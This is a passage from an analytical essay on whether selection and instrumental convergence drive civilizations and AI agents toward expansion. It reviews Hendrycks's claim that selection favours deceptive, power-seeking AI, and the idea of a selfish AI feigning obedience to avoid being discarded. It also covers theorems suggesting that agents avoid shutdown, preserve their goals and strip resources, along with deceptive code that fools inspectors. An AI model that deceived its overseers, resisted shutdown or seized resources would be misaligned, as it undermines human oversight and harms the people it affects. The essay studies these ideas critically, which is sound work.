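If machines come to make the important decisions, the effect of competition will depend partly on whether natural selection acts on them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that he relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Hendrycks thought AI systems would meet all three. He expected companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and he thought those systems would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

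Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. People currently decide which AI systems to copy and which to abandon, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems "domesticated". They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, because an army could breed machines to kill.

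AI development differs in other ways from biological evolution, which mostly proceeds by small changes that parents pass to their offspring. Engineers can redesign a system in one large step, and they copy ideas from competing products, which mixes the lines of descent.

Hendrycks's supporters can reply that market pressure will force developers to choose dangerous systems even if nobody wants them. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under commercial competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. These difficulties make AI hard to control, but they do not by themselves favour selfish systems.

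A selfish system might also pretend to be obedient so that its developers would keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and responding. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

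Boudry and Friederich's argument is convincing while someone supervises the copying, but they agree with Hendrycks that machines would be dangerous if they reproduced on their own and competed for resources, which they call "going feral". A self-replicating probe many light years from home would nearly fit that description. Selection could then act on its descendants, but it would have little effect if the copying were very accurate or if the machines were intelligent and planned their own development. Boudry and Friederich expect advanced AI to do such planning and see no reason why it would leave its future to blind selection.

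Domestication leaves the breeders' own motives unexplained. If the breeders are competing for territory, they may deliberately choose machines that are good at acquiring it, and these machines would expand even without blind selection.

### When one competitor wins

Competition may end because somebody wins. Berezin tries to prove that it must. He considers *N* + 1 agents, numbered from 0 to *N*, where agent *n* begins with resources *s* − *nε*. Here *s* is the leader's starting amount and *ε* is a small difference. All of them invest everything in getting more. After *t* rounds, the leader's share is

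s^t / [s^t + (s − ε)^t + … + (s − Nε)^t],

which approaches 1 as *t* grows. If two agents start with 100 and 99 units, the leader has 73 per cent of the total after 100 rounds and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. Once its share passes one half, Berezin argues, the others cannot overthrow it even by combining everything they have.

The proof assumes that the richer agent multiplies its resources by a larger factor in every round. If both agents grew by the same percentage, the ratio of their resources would stay at 100 to 99. The assumption seems especially doubtful for space, where the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can reach new resources, however rich they are. Berezin also claims that the winner's resources would collapse into a black hole, but a single winner could emerge without that happening.

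Assadi offers more realistic ways for one power to pull ahead. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. That is somewhat generous, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. A country could also pull ahead if its rivals stagnated. If it grew by 3 per cent a year while they did not grow, it would go from 15 to 95 per cent in about 160 years.

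But economic dominance does not guarantee control. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make attacking it extremely dangerous. A country might also conquer its rivals without being much richer than they are, if it learned to block nuclear missiles and they could not.

If one competitor wins, what happens next depends on its goals, which are the subject of the single-agent argument. That argument did not explain how dominant agents get their goals, and a history of competition would partly explain this. Assadi warns that competition may change what actors value before anyone stops it. An agent that emerged from a long struggle for territory may therefore value territory for its own sake. A singleton formed early, by a treaty among states that feared such a struggle, is more likely to value restraint.

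A victory may also be temporary. If a world government breaks up after 10,000 years, its successor states will compete again, and selection can resume.

### Attack, defence and inspection

Whether competition ends depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. If attackers have a large advantage, one power may be able to conquer the others and then forbid probe launches. If defenders have the advantage, small communities can survive without expanding, but nobody can stop a neighbour from launching probes. A civilization could best stay compact if it had strong defences against outsiders and an authority that could stop any of its own members from expanding.

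The authority would also have to know when somebody was preparing to launch. Fast launches would be hard to hide because they need so much energy. Bringing a 15-tonne probe to 80 per cent of light speed takes about 20 million times as much energy as bringing a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent. The small, slow probe would be easier to launch in secret, but it would need more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. Inspectors who discovered it 300 years after launch could still get there first with a ship travelling at 10 per cent of light speed.

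It may be harder to tell what a machine is for. A robot that mines asteroids and builds copies of itself could be ordinary industrial equipment or the payload of a probe, depending on its instructions, so inspectors would have to read its software. Such inspections can be unreliable. Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest, an annual programming competition, write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, its organizers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a scenario in which two states inspect each other's warheads. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a state could get credit for dismantling a fake. According to Assadi, Lennart Heim commented that this trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does, although people could still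 misinterpret what had been proved.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code and changing themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to read and rewrite as our brains are for us. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

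## What does selection reward?

If no treaty, government or victor ends the competition, selection continues, and Olson expects it to favour whoever seeks the most resources. But a competitor might win by spreading fastest, using its resources most efficiently, or staying hidden. These strategies can conflict. Hanson's fastest colonists leave most of a star's energy unused, and a civilization that collected all of it would struggle to hide.

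### Capturing energy and using it well

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that living things compete above all for available energy. Selection favours the organisms best at directing this energy towards preserving their species. At first, these organisms only take energy from their competitors. But if some energy is still unused, selection also favours organisms that can tap it, and the total flow of energy through living things rises.

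The flow can rise because there is more living matter, or because the same amount of matter passes through the cycle of life faster. Lotka imagined farmers who could grow crops twice as fast and harvest two a year. The fields would hold no more plants than before at any one time, but they would feed twice as many people.

Lotka attached several conditions to this argument:

- Some available energy must remain unused.
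- If life is to grow in total mass, some suitable matter must remain unused too.
- Organisms able to exploit the surplus must actually arise, because selection can only choose among the types that exist. Lotka thought it probable that they would arise sooner or later.
- The flow rises only as far as is "compatible with the constraints", a phrase whose exact meaning he left for later research.

Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". That seems too strong, because those laws do not guarantee that the right organisms will appear.

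Space meets the first two conditions very well, so Lotka's argument favours expansion as long as unclaimed stars remain within reach. When energy is limited, however, he expected the organisms that use it most efficiently to have the advantage. Efficiency would therefore matter more once civilizations had claimed every star they could reach. Ćirković's compact civilizations might do well then, if they had kept their home systems.

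Lotka's argument also supports hoarding less than it may seem to. It concerns the energy organisms use to preserve their kind, so stored energy does not count until someone uses it. In *Energy and Evolution*, Van Valen makes this more precise by proposing that selection maximizes "expansive energy", the energy used for growth and reproduction.

Suppose one lineage captures 100 units of energy a year and puts half of it into new colonies, while another captures 80 units and puts in 70 per cent. If a colony takes the same amount of energy for either lineage to build, the second grows faster, because it puts 56 units into colonies and the first puts in 50. A civilization that captured a whole galaxy's energy and used it all to prove theorems would be ambitious in Olson's sense, but it would leave no successors.

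Exact copying would weaken the argument because the third condition might not hold. Lotka could rely on nature to keep producing new types of organism, but if civilizations copied their values and designs without error, new types would appear only when somebody chose to create them.

### Would a civilization with other aims fall behind?

Two neighbouring civilizations might start to expand at about the same time, one wanting only to expand and the other wanting to fill the universe with people who lead good lives. The first seems certain to win, since it has nothing else to spend its resources on. Some writers on the long-term future reply that the second can compete just as hard and pursue its own aims once the competition is over.

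Its probes would have to carry an extra instruction about what to eventually do with the stars. A probe already needs an enormous store of data on engineering and astronomy, so the instruction might add only a billionth to that store, which is a small part of the probe. If this slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years, a distance light covers in less than four days. Collisions with dust and the uneven spacing of stars would affect its progress far more.

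Even a tiny handicap in speed would decide a race that went on forever, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. If the slower civilization started ten light years ahead, the faster one would have to travel 10 trillion light years to overtake it. According to *Space races*, Sandberg's study of fast settlement, the farthest galaxies anyone could reach are about 15 billion light years away.

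This reasoning requires patience that Assadi was unsure people would have. If each colony spent one year on art and friendship before preparing the next launch, a rival that advanced at half the speed of light without pausing would be 500 light years ahead after a thousand hops. Only those too far behind the frontier to help with expansion, or those who had reached the last unclaimed stars, could use their resources for anything other than expanding.

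The civilization's aims must also survive the journey. Animals would probably lose them, because mutation would produce descendants that cared only about expansion. Machines that copied their instructions exactly would keep the original aims, which makes the patient strategy much more plausible. Selection would then reward rapid expansion without determining what the winners wanted it for.

However, a civilization that cares about other people's lives cannot copy everything a ruthless rival does. Suppose two equally strong groups, A and B, compete for a galaxy. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of getting it. A group that attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning it and a 35 per cent chance of ruining it for everyone. B cares only about owning the galaxy, so it would attack. A values owning the galaxy at 100, B's owning it at 70 and its ruin at 0.

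If A moves first, attacking is worth 65 to it, waiting for B to attack is worth 45.5, and giving up the galaxy is worth 70. A therefore gives up the galaxy, although it is as strong as B. Exact copying does not help, because A's disadvantage comes from the values it is trying to preserve. The disadvantage matters less where defence is so strong that attacks are hopeless.

### How much is extra speed worth?

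Even a patient civilization might have to use up most of its resources to keep pace. In *Space races*, Sandberg considers a group that turns a share *f* of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect conversion, the speed of the probes is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where *c* is the speed of light. The table shows what a group can do with a thousand times the mass of one probe.

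| Share of matter made into probes | Number of probes | Speed (share of light speed) | Years to travel 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 86.6% | 115,470 |
| 10% | 100 | 99.5% | 100,504 |
| 1% | 10 | 99.995% | 100,005 |

Moving from the first row to the second saves about 15,000 years but leaves the group with a fifth as many probes. Moving from the second to the third saves only another 500 years and cuts the number of probes by a further factor of ten. Dust and radiation also damage faster probes more. Unless a group is in a close race, extra speed soon stops being worth these losses.

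A civilization that can turn matter into energy could send a 500-tonne probe to each of 250 billion stars at 96 per cent of light speed using less than a trillionth of the Sun's mass. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would take a very small fraction of the resources it could reach. He sees two cases in which using up almost everything could still make sense. In one, so few probes survive that the senders need enormous numbers of them. In the other, rivals have reached the highest practical speed and launch more and more probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one of theirs arrives first.

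A simple model of a contest shows how wasteful the second case could be. Suppose that two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each chooses how much to spend, and its share of the new galaxy is

a^k / (a^k + b^k),

where *a* is its own spending, *b* is its rival's, and *k* measures how strongly extra spending affects the result. Neither group can gain by changing its spending once both are spending *k*/4 of a galaxy. If *k* is 1, each uses up a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns, and they divide the new galaxy equally. If *k* is 0.01, they use up only half a per cent of a galaxy between them.

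Writers who have debated the waste caused by racing disagree mainly about whether using more resources has much effect. Some think a small fraction of a civilization's resources is enough to send plenty of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so using more would achieve little. Others reply that a group could still gain by sending more colony ships, or warships to escort them.

Hanson's model does not settle this because it doesn't estimate what share of all resources the colonists consume. They could use a lot of energy by our standards and still leave nearly all of the available energy unused. A wave of colonists moving at half the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to cross the galaxy. If they collected all the Sun's light for that long, they would use about one part in 74 million of the energy in the Sun's mass.

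An online essay, *Relativistic Colonization*, is much more pessimistic. It describes probes that collect matter and copy themselves in flight. Because they arrive in large numbers, they can settle a whole galaxy at once, so they would beat an ordinary probe that had to stop and build others first. But they would have to bring all the matter they collected up to their own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The essay concludes that competition between such probes could waste a large part, perhaps most, of the resources within reach.

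A commenter objected that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes a great deal of energy and saves little time. The faster probe does need about 3.5 times as much energy. But over a billion light years it arrives about 9 million years sooner, which is a tiny fraction of the trip but a decisive lead if the first to arrive takes everything. The objection is stronger against collecting matter on the way, because every detour and stop takes time. The essay's author accepted that this would require a huge amount of energy, and suggested that probes would compete mainly to make as few stops as possible.

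### Getting rich before racing

Sandberg finds that if two groups with mature technology start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it. The group with more resources can send faster probes to the same targets. This gives competitors a reason to acquire resources before they race.

In one of his examples, the first group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and uses them to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The second group has only enough resources to travel at 55 per cent of light speed, so the same journey would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can reach the target in 214 years. It wins only if it spends at least 7 years, and no more than about 40, gathering resources. The first group could have avoided defeat by doing the same.

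Waiting can also be an advantage when technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates that for a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the trip faster by one part in a billion.

Being richer helps less once everyone can reach the highest practical speed, because extra resources then mainly provide more probes. A group may also not need a large army to protect what it has already claimed. Sandberg assumes that nobody would invade for profit, because the owners could destroy their resources first. A civilization could then save its resources for a colder universe, where they could be far more useful. He warns that using them too early could waste all but a tiny fraction of their potential value, and that distant colonies might do this if they had not agreed on rules before losing contact.

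Selection also has few generations in which to act if colonists travel in long jumps. Suppose one type of colonist leaves 10 per cent more successors in each generation than another. If they start in equal numbers, the first type outnumbers the second by nearly 14,000 to one after 100 generations, but by only 1.21 to one after two. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a probe flies directly to another galaxy and its copies then settle the stars there, which takes about two generations.

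More stops could make sense on the longest journeys because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe. *Space races* reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86 per cent farther if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed. Stopping that often would still produce only about ten generations in 10 billion years, enough for the first type to outnumber the second by 2.6 to one. With so few generations and nearly exact copying, the values of whoever launched the first probes would matter much more than any later selection.

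### Staying hidden

Selection might also remove civilizations that attract attention. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent supposes that life is fairly common and that encounters between species from different planets often end in the extinction of one of them. An inhabited planet is hard to find unless its inhabitants reveal themselves. The best strategy for most species may therefore be to avoid competition by hiding the fact that their planet is worth taking.

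Kent points out that a species need not be clever to survive by being inconspicuous. Some species might hide on purpose, while others might survive because they lacked the initiative to explore or because predators did not recognize them as alive. Either way, most surviving species would be hard to see.

The obvious difficulty is that an attack can reveal the attacker. If species A destroys a noisy neighbour, species C may notice that the noise has stopped and go looking for A. Fear of this might deter A, but if it deters everyone, noisy species are safe. Kent therefore claims only that selection may have made conspicuous life much rarer. He adds that even cautious species might destroy a noisy neighbour to stop it from drawing predators to the area. He admits that this may not be the most likely outcome of competition, even if life has arisen on many planets.

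Kent's argument applies better to a civilization on one planet than to one already expanding. If predators destroyed 90 per cent of conspicuous colonies, a civilization with 1,000 of them could still expect to keep about 100. A species that could hunt down every colony would need forces over an enormous region, so it would itself have had to expand. Kent does allow for a dominant predator that stays hidden. Such a species might have access to a galaxy's resources while visibly using few of them.

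Hidden civilizations also leave no colonies, so their share of the total can grow by selection only if other civilizations are destroyed. The threat Sandberg describes, to destroy resources before an invader gets them, would discourage attacks meant to seize resources, but not attacks by a species that wanted only to silence its neighbours.

Exact copying could preserve a habit of caution for billions of years, but one group that sent out signals or probes could reveal the existence of all the others.

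### Toads and beetles at the edge

Biologists have studied selection at moving frontiers on Earth. People introduced cane toads to Australia in 1935, and the toads have been spreading since. According to Live Science (2006), they advanced by about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s and by nearly 50 kilometres a year in the early 2000s.

To find out why, Phillips, Brown and colleagues waited for the toads to arrive at a site about 60 kilometres east of Darwin (*Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, 2006). The first toads to arrive had longer legs than those that came later, up to 6 per cent longer than average.

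Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that toads from the invasion front had more endurance than toads from an area colonized long before, but were no faster. Their longer legs may therefore not have increased their speed. Radio-tracking showed that front toads also move more often, go farther each time and follow straighter paths.

Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call the underlying process "spatial sorting". The toads that travel farthest meet at the front and breed with one another. Some of their young inherit the traits of both parents and travel farther still. These traits can accumulate at the front simply because they carry toads there, even if they don't help a toad survive or have more young.

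The toads' advance was a single uncontrolled event, so other causes may have helped speed it up. Two teams therefore ran the same kind of invasion many times in the laboratory, with and without evolution at the front. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (2017), Ochocki and Miller released bean beetles at one end of a row of Petri dishes connected by short tubes. Each dish held seven black-eyed peas for the beetles to lay their eggs on, and each generation had two hours to move between dishes.

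In half of the populations, the beetles then bred wherever they had gone. In the other half, the experimenters mixed all the beetles together and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. This shuffling did not move the front of the population, but it stopped the fast travellers from gathering and breeding there.

Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used the same method with flour beetles. The results below compare evolving populations with shuffled ones.

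| | Bean beetles (Ochocki and Miller) | Flour beetles (Weiss-Lehman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 9 evolving, 9 shuffled | 60 in total |
| Generations | 10 | 8 |
| Spread | 8.9% farther | 6% faster |
| Variance in spread between populations | 41 times as large | Almost twice as large |
| Reproduction at the front | No clear difference | Growth rate 9.9% lower |

Evolution made the bean beetles spread faster on average, as expected from Hanson's argument, but the effect was small. It also made how fast they spread much less predictable. Most of the evolving populations outran most of the shuffled ones, but the two slowest populations were evolving ones.

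Both teams suspect that chance explains much of this variation. Often only one or two bean beetles founded the colony in the farthest dish, and their descendants founded the next. Any genes those few beetles carried could spread with the front, even harmful ones. This process, which biologists call "gene surfing", may explain why the flour beetles at the front reproduced more slowly. Expansion into space might likewise spread whatever habits the first few colonists happened to have.

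In both experiments, selection favoured beetles that moved on, and in one of them those beetles turned their surroundings into offspring less effectively than the beetles behind them. These results fit Olson's picture of maximizers less well than Hanson's picture of colonists who abandon most of what they reach. Neither experiment tested whether selection favours acquiring resources.

Exact copying would change some of these results. Both teams thought selection had acted mostly on differences already present among the founding beetles rather than on new mutations. Civilizations that copy themselves perfectly could therefore still undergo this selection if their founders differed, but it would stop once the fastest founding type took over the front. Beetles can become faster than any founder because mating combines the traits of two fast parents.

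Plants that reproduce without mating may be a better comparison. Ochocki and Miller report that in an experiment with such plants, evolution made the results more uniform, and they suggest that the fastest lineage takes over the front. If the same is true of machines, the winner would be easier to predict from a list of the founders.

The spacing of habitats also matters. *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes* (Williams, Kendall and Levine, 2016) reports that after six generations, evolving populations had spread 11 per cent farther than non-evolving ones across continuous habitat and 200 per cent farther across the most fragmented habitat. Stars are also far apart, so selection for crossing gaps could be strong in space, although a ship, unlike a seed, can be aimed at a destination.

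An advanced civilization also could not repeat the toads' fivefold acceleration. The toads started far below the speed their bodies could eventually reach. Probes that already travel at 99 per cent of light speed can never go more than about 1 per cent faster, although selection could still shorten their stops.

### Richer people, fewer children

Human history gives a reason to doubt that selection keeps people focused on reproduction. As countries grew richer, their people generally had fewer children, although they could have afforded more. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two. Natural selection gave people desires, such as those for sex and status, that used to lead to large families, but with contraception and modern careers they no longer do.

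In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that the fall in birth rates may not last, because children from large families tend to have larger families themselves. This is a more general form of the argument about the Amish.

This could happen quickly. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population belongs to a group whose couples have six children each, while all other couples have 1.5 on average. If all the children follow their parents' example, the group becomes a majority in four generations. If 30 per cent of the group's children leave it in each generation and live like everyone else, this takes six generations.

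But the group must keep its birth rate high and keep its children from leaving. If its couples had only 2.5 children and 30 per cent of them left, 1.75 would remain to replace each couple, and the group would shrink. Whether fertility recovers therefore depends on whether a group can resist the changes that lowered fertility in the rest of the population.

Exact copying would make it much easier to pass on a wish to multiply. A digital mind could give its copies the same wish, and none of them would grow up to want something else. It could also aim directly at making copies, so that no invention could separate satisfying its desires from reproducing, the way contraception did for humans. But a civilization that wanted few descendants could pass on that preference just as reliably, and would lose ground only if another group wanted more.

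Wealth weakened the link between resources and reproduction, but it did not stop people from wanting resources. People who have fewer children usually keep earning and consuming, and a society with a shrinking population can still use more energy every year.

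## Do most goals call for unlimited resources?

Some human desires for resources are evidently hard to satisfy, but the argument from a single dominant agent depends on the much broader claim that more resources would help with almost any goal, however much the agent already owned. Several authors have tried to prove parts of this claim mathematically, and others dispute what the proofs establish.

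### An agent that strips what it does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a model universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there. Actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent values the final state of each region separately, adds up these values, and follows the plan with the highest total.

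They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it may use resources at first but later replaces them and produces new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch is available in a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent, and the new resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is because a plan that spares the region gains nothing there and achieves less in total everywhere else.

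Caring a little about the region does not protect it. If Δ*u* is the most that the region's state could matter to the agent, every optimal plan still takes resources from it when

gain elsewhere > Δu.

For example, a civilization might value an untouched galaxy at 5 units and lose all of that value by using it. It would spare the galaxy if the resources there were worth 3 units elsewhere, and use it if they were worth 8.

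Tipler claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere would not protect humanity, because an agent could take those resources and Earth's as well. It would spare Earth only if it would lose more than it gained by stripping the planet.

This reply works only while the agent has a use for more resources, as their own toy example shows. In the "Bit Universe", each region holds a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

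Suppose the agent cares only about a home region with four 0s, and that 100 distant regions hold four bits each. Using only its home region, it could burn two bits and turn the other two into 1s. If it instead burns the four bits of one distant region, it can turn all four home bits into 1s, the best possible result. The other 396 distant bits are then useless to it. The theorem no longer implies that the agent will take them, although it might do so anyway, since it does not care what happens to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this in their example by assuming that the other regions contain enough 0s to use up the energy.

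The model also leaves out risk. The agent knows the result of every action, so it never has to deal with a rebelling colony or a malfunctioning machine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents could only approximate the best plan, and that the model can include other agents only if the first agent can predict them. Their theorem shows what an agent will do if extra resources are useful and safe to collect, but it doesn't show how many goals make them useful.

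### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to count such goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, published 2021). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It follows a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in every state. An optimal policy earns the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor.

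To say what "most" goals favour, they take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among them. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a relabelled copy of everything a second action leads to, and the agent cannot reach either set in another way. Then the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffles as the second.

A small example shows how the counting works. A civilization can stay at home forever, or launch a ship and then settle permanently at star B or star C. It is so patient that only its final state matters. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can go to the three final states in six ways:

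| Reward at home | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Stay |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Stay |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Launch |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Launch |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Launch |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Launch |

Launching is best in four cases out of six. If the ship could settle at any of 100 stars, launching would be best in 100 cases out of 101.

The count ignores how much better the best choice is. A civilization that would gain one part in a trillion by launching counts for as much as one that would gain a galaxy's worth of happy lives. Turner and colleagues do have a measure of how well an agent can expect to do, which they call power. The philosopher David Thorstad explains it in a critique of their work (Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). The power of a state *s* is

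POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, *V\**(*s*) is the total discounted reward under the best policy from that state, and *E* is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. The fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

If every final state has a random reward between 0 and 1 and the agent can choose among *n* of them, this formula gives *n*/(*n* + 1). One option gives a power of 0.5, ten give 0.91, 100 give 0.99, and a million give 0.999999. The first 100 options add far more power than all the rest together, because an agent with 100 random options almost always has one with a reward close to 1. Extra stars would be worth much more if each one added to the reward instead of offering another way to earn it.

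Options are also different from resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad points out that "power" in their theorem means the ability to achieve whatever the agent wants, such as drinking green tea or saving the whales.

### Do more options away from home matter?

Thorstad also argues that the counting depends too much on how we describe the options. Turner and colleagues infer that most agents would avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would choose to enter it.

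Turner and colleagues could accept this odd result, but then a designer could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, but then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do.

The example of the three final states has the same weakness. If we describe staying at home as a choice among ten simulated worlds, ten of the 12 final states are at home. Launching is then best in only one case out of six, although the civilization's situation has not changed.

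Someone who expects expansion can reply that a civilization can launch a ship and keep its simulated worlds, so launching adds options without removing any. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a result about this kind of case for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agents' goals are random in that each outcome is equally likely to be the one they value most.

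In Tarsney's model, one position gives an agent more power than another if it allows every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and some others too. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's choices in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that energy, money and computing power may widen an agent's choices in this way, although he says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

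He also concedes that real choices rarely fit these conditions, because most choices close off some possibilities. In such cases, we may be unable to say which position gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

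Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds almost every outcome excellent. If only one of the four outcomes is bad, this agent prefers the first position, because it guarantees a good outcome and the second leaves a one-in-six chance of the bad one. A "hard to please" agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from one third to one half. A civilization could face a similar choice if expansion offered a chance of something magnificent but made a catastrophe harder to rule out.

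### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random. He gives each possible history of the world a score for how well it satisfies the agent. A history includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can dislike collecting resources even if they would be useful. Gallow makes three assumptions about the scores:

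- No history has a higher expected score than any other.
- A score is as likely to fall a given distance above this common average as the same distance below it.
- The scores of some histories tell us nothing about the scores of others.

He proves that, for any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. So if only two actions are available, each has an even chance of being chosen. If there are three or more, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.

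Suppose a civilization has two plans for staying at home, each with one certain result, and one plan for expansion with 100 equally likely results. If each result's score is drawn at random from a normal distribution, the civilization chooses expansion about 25 per cent of the time and each home plan about 37 per cent. The expected value of expansion is an average of 100 scores, so it tends to be middling, and at least one home plan usually scores higher. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance than the alternatives.

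He does find some support for Bostrom. In simple cases, an agent with random desires tends to preserve them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be sure to take the first prize. If the scores it gives these three outcomes all vary in the same way, it keeps its desires two times out of three, because keeping them gives it two chances of the best result instead of one.

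Agents with random desires also tend to make choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one a day, and each day can either take that day's prize or wait for the next. The first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so on the first day the agent waits four times out of five.

This tendency could favour delay as well as expansion. A civilization that wants to keep its options open would have a reason to wait, because it can always launch a self-replicating probe later but may be unable to recall one after launch. As noted earlier, even a long delay would lose it very little within the Milky Way.

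Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that seeking more choices is not the same as seeking safety. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, there are 11 possible plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would therefore have a 10-in-11 chance of starting by playing, although playing all ten rounds would leave it only a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

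Gallow also distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible might find better technology useful in principle, but developing it would delay the milk. Bostrom's near-zero-cost argument is meant to get from the first claim to the second on the grounds that resources would be almost free. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires.

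### What the random model leaves out

When Gallow posted a draft for comment, a reader objected that his models include no actions like building better technology or gathering resources. These actions matter because they put the agent in a better position later. Gallow's result compares complete plans with each other, but Bostrom's thesis is about how a good plan is likely to begin.

For example, a civilization might have three possible projects if it does not gather resources and nine if it does. If each of these 12 plans is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that its favourite begins with gathering resources.

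This is a good reply to the claim that resource acquisition has no advantage. Gallow accepted that acquisition would be more likely if more plans began with it, but pointed out that those plans may also be less predictable, which would make acquisition less likely. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a realistic case.

The reader also described a case in which technology adds no choices but makes each action more effective. In a simple version, an agent wants to move a dial from zero to some other setting. It can move the dial by at most one unit without technology and by up to 100 with it. If the settings that agents want are spread evenly between −100 and 100, then 99 per cent of agents need the technology. But once an agent has reached the setting it wants, a machine that could move the dial by 1,000 units would be no use to it.

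Gallow's assumption that the scores are unrelated is also unrealistic. If it were true, knowing that an agent wanted a million statues wouldn't help us predict how it felt about a million and one. Most goals we can imagine give similar histories similar scores. If an agent likes each additional statue, more stone will help it, and resources are widely useful because of this pattern. Since Gallow's model removes such patterns, we can't use it to estimate how often they occur in actual goals.

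### When home is almost enough

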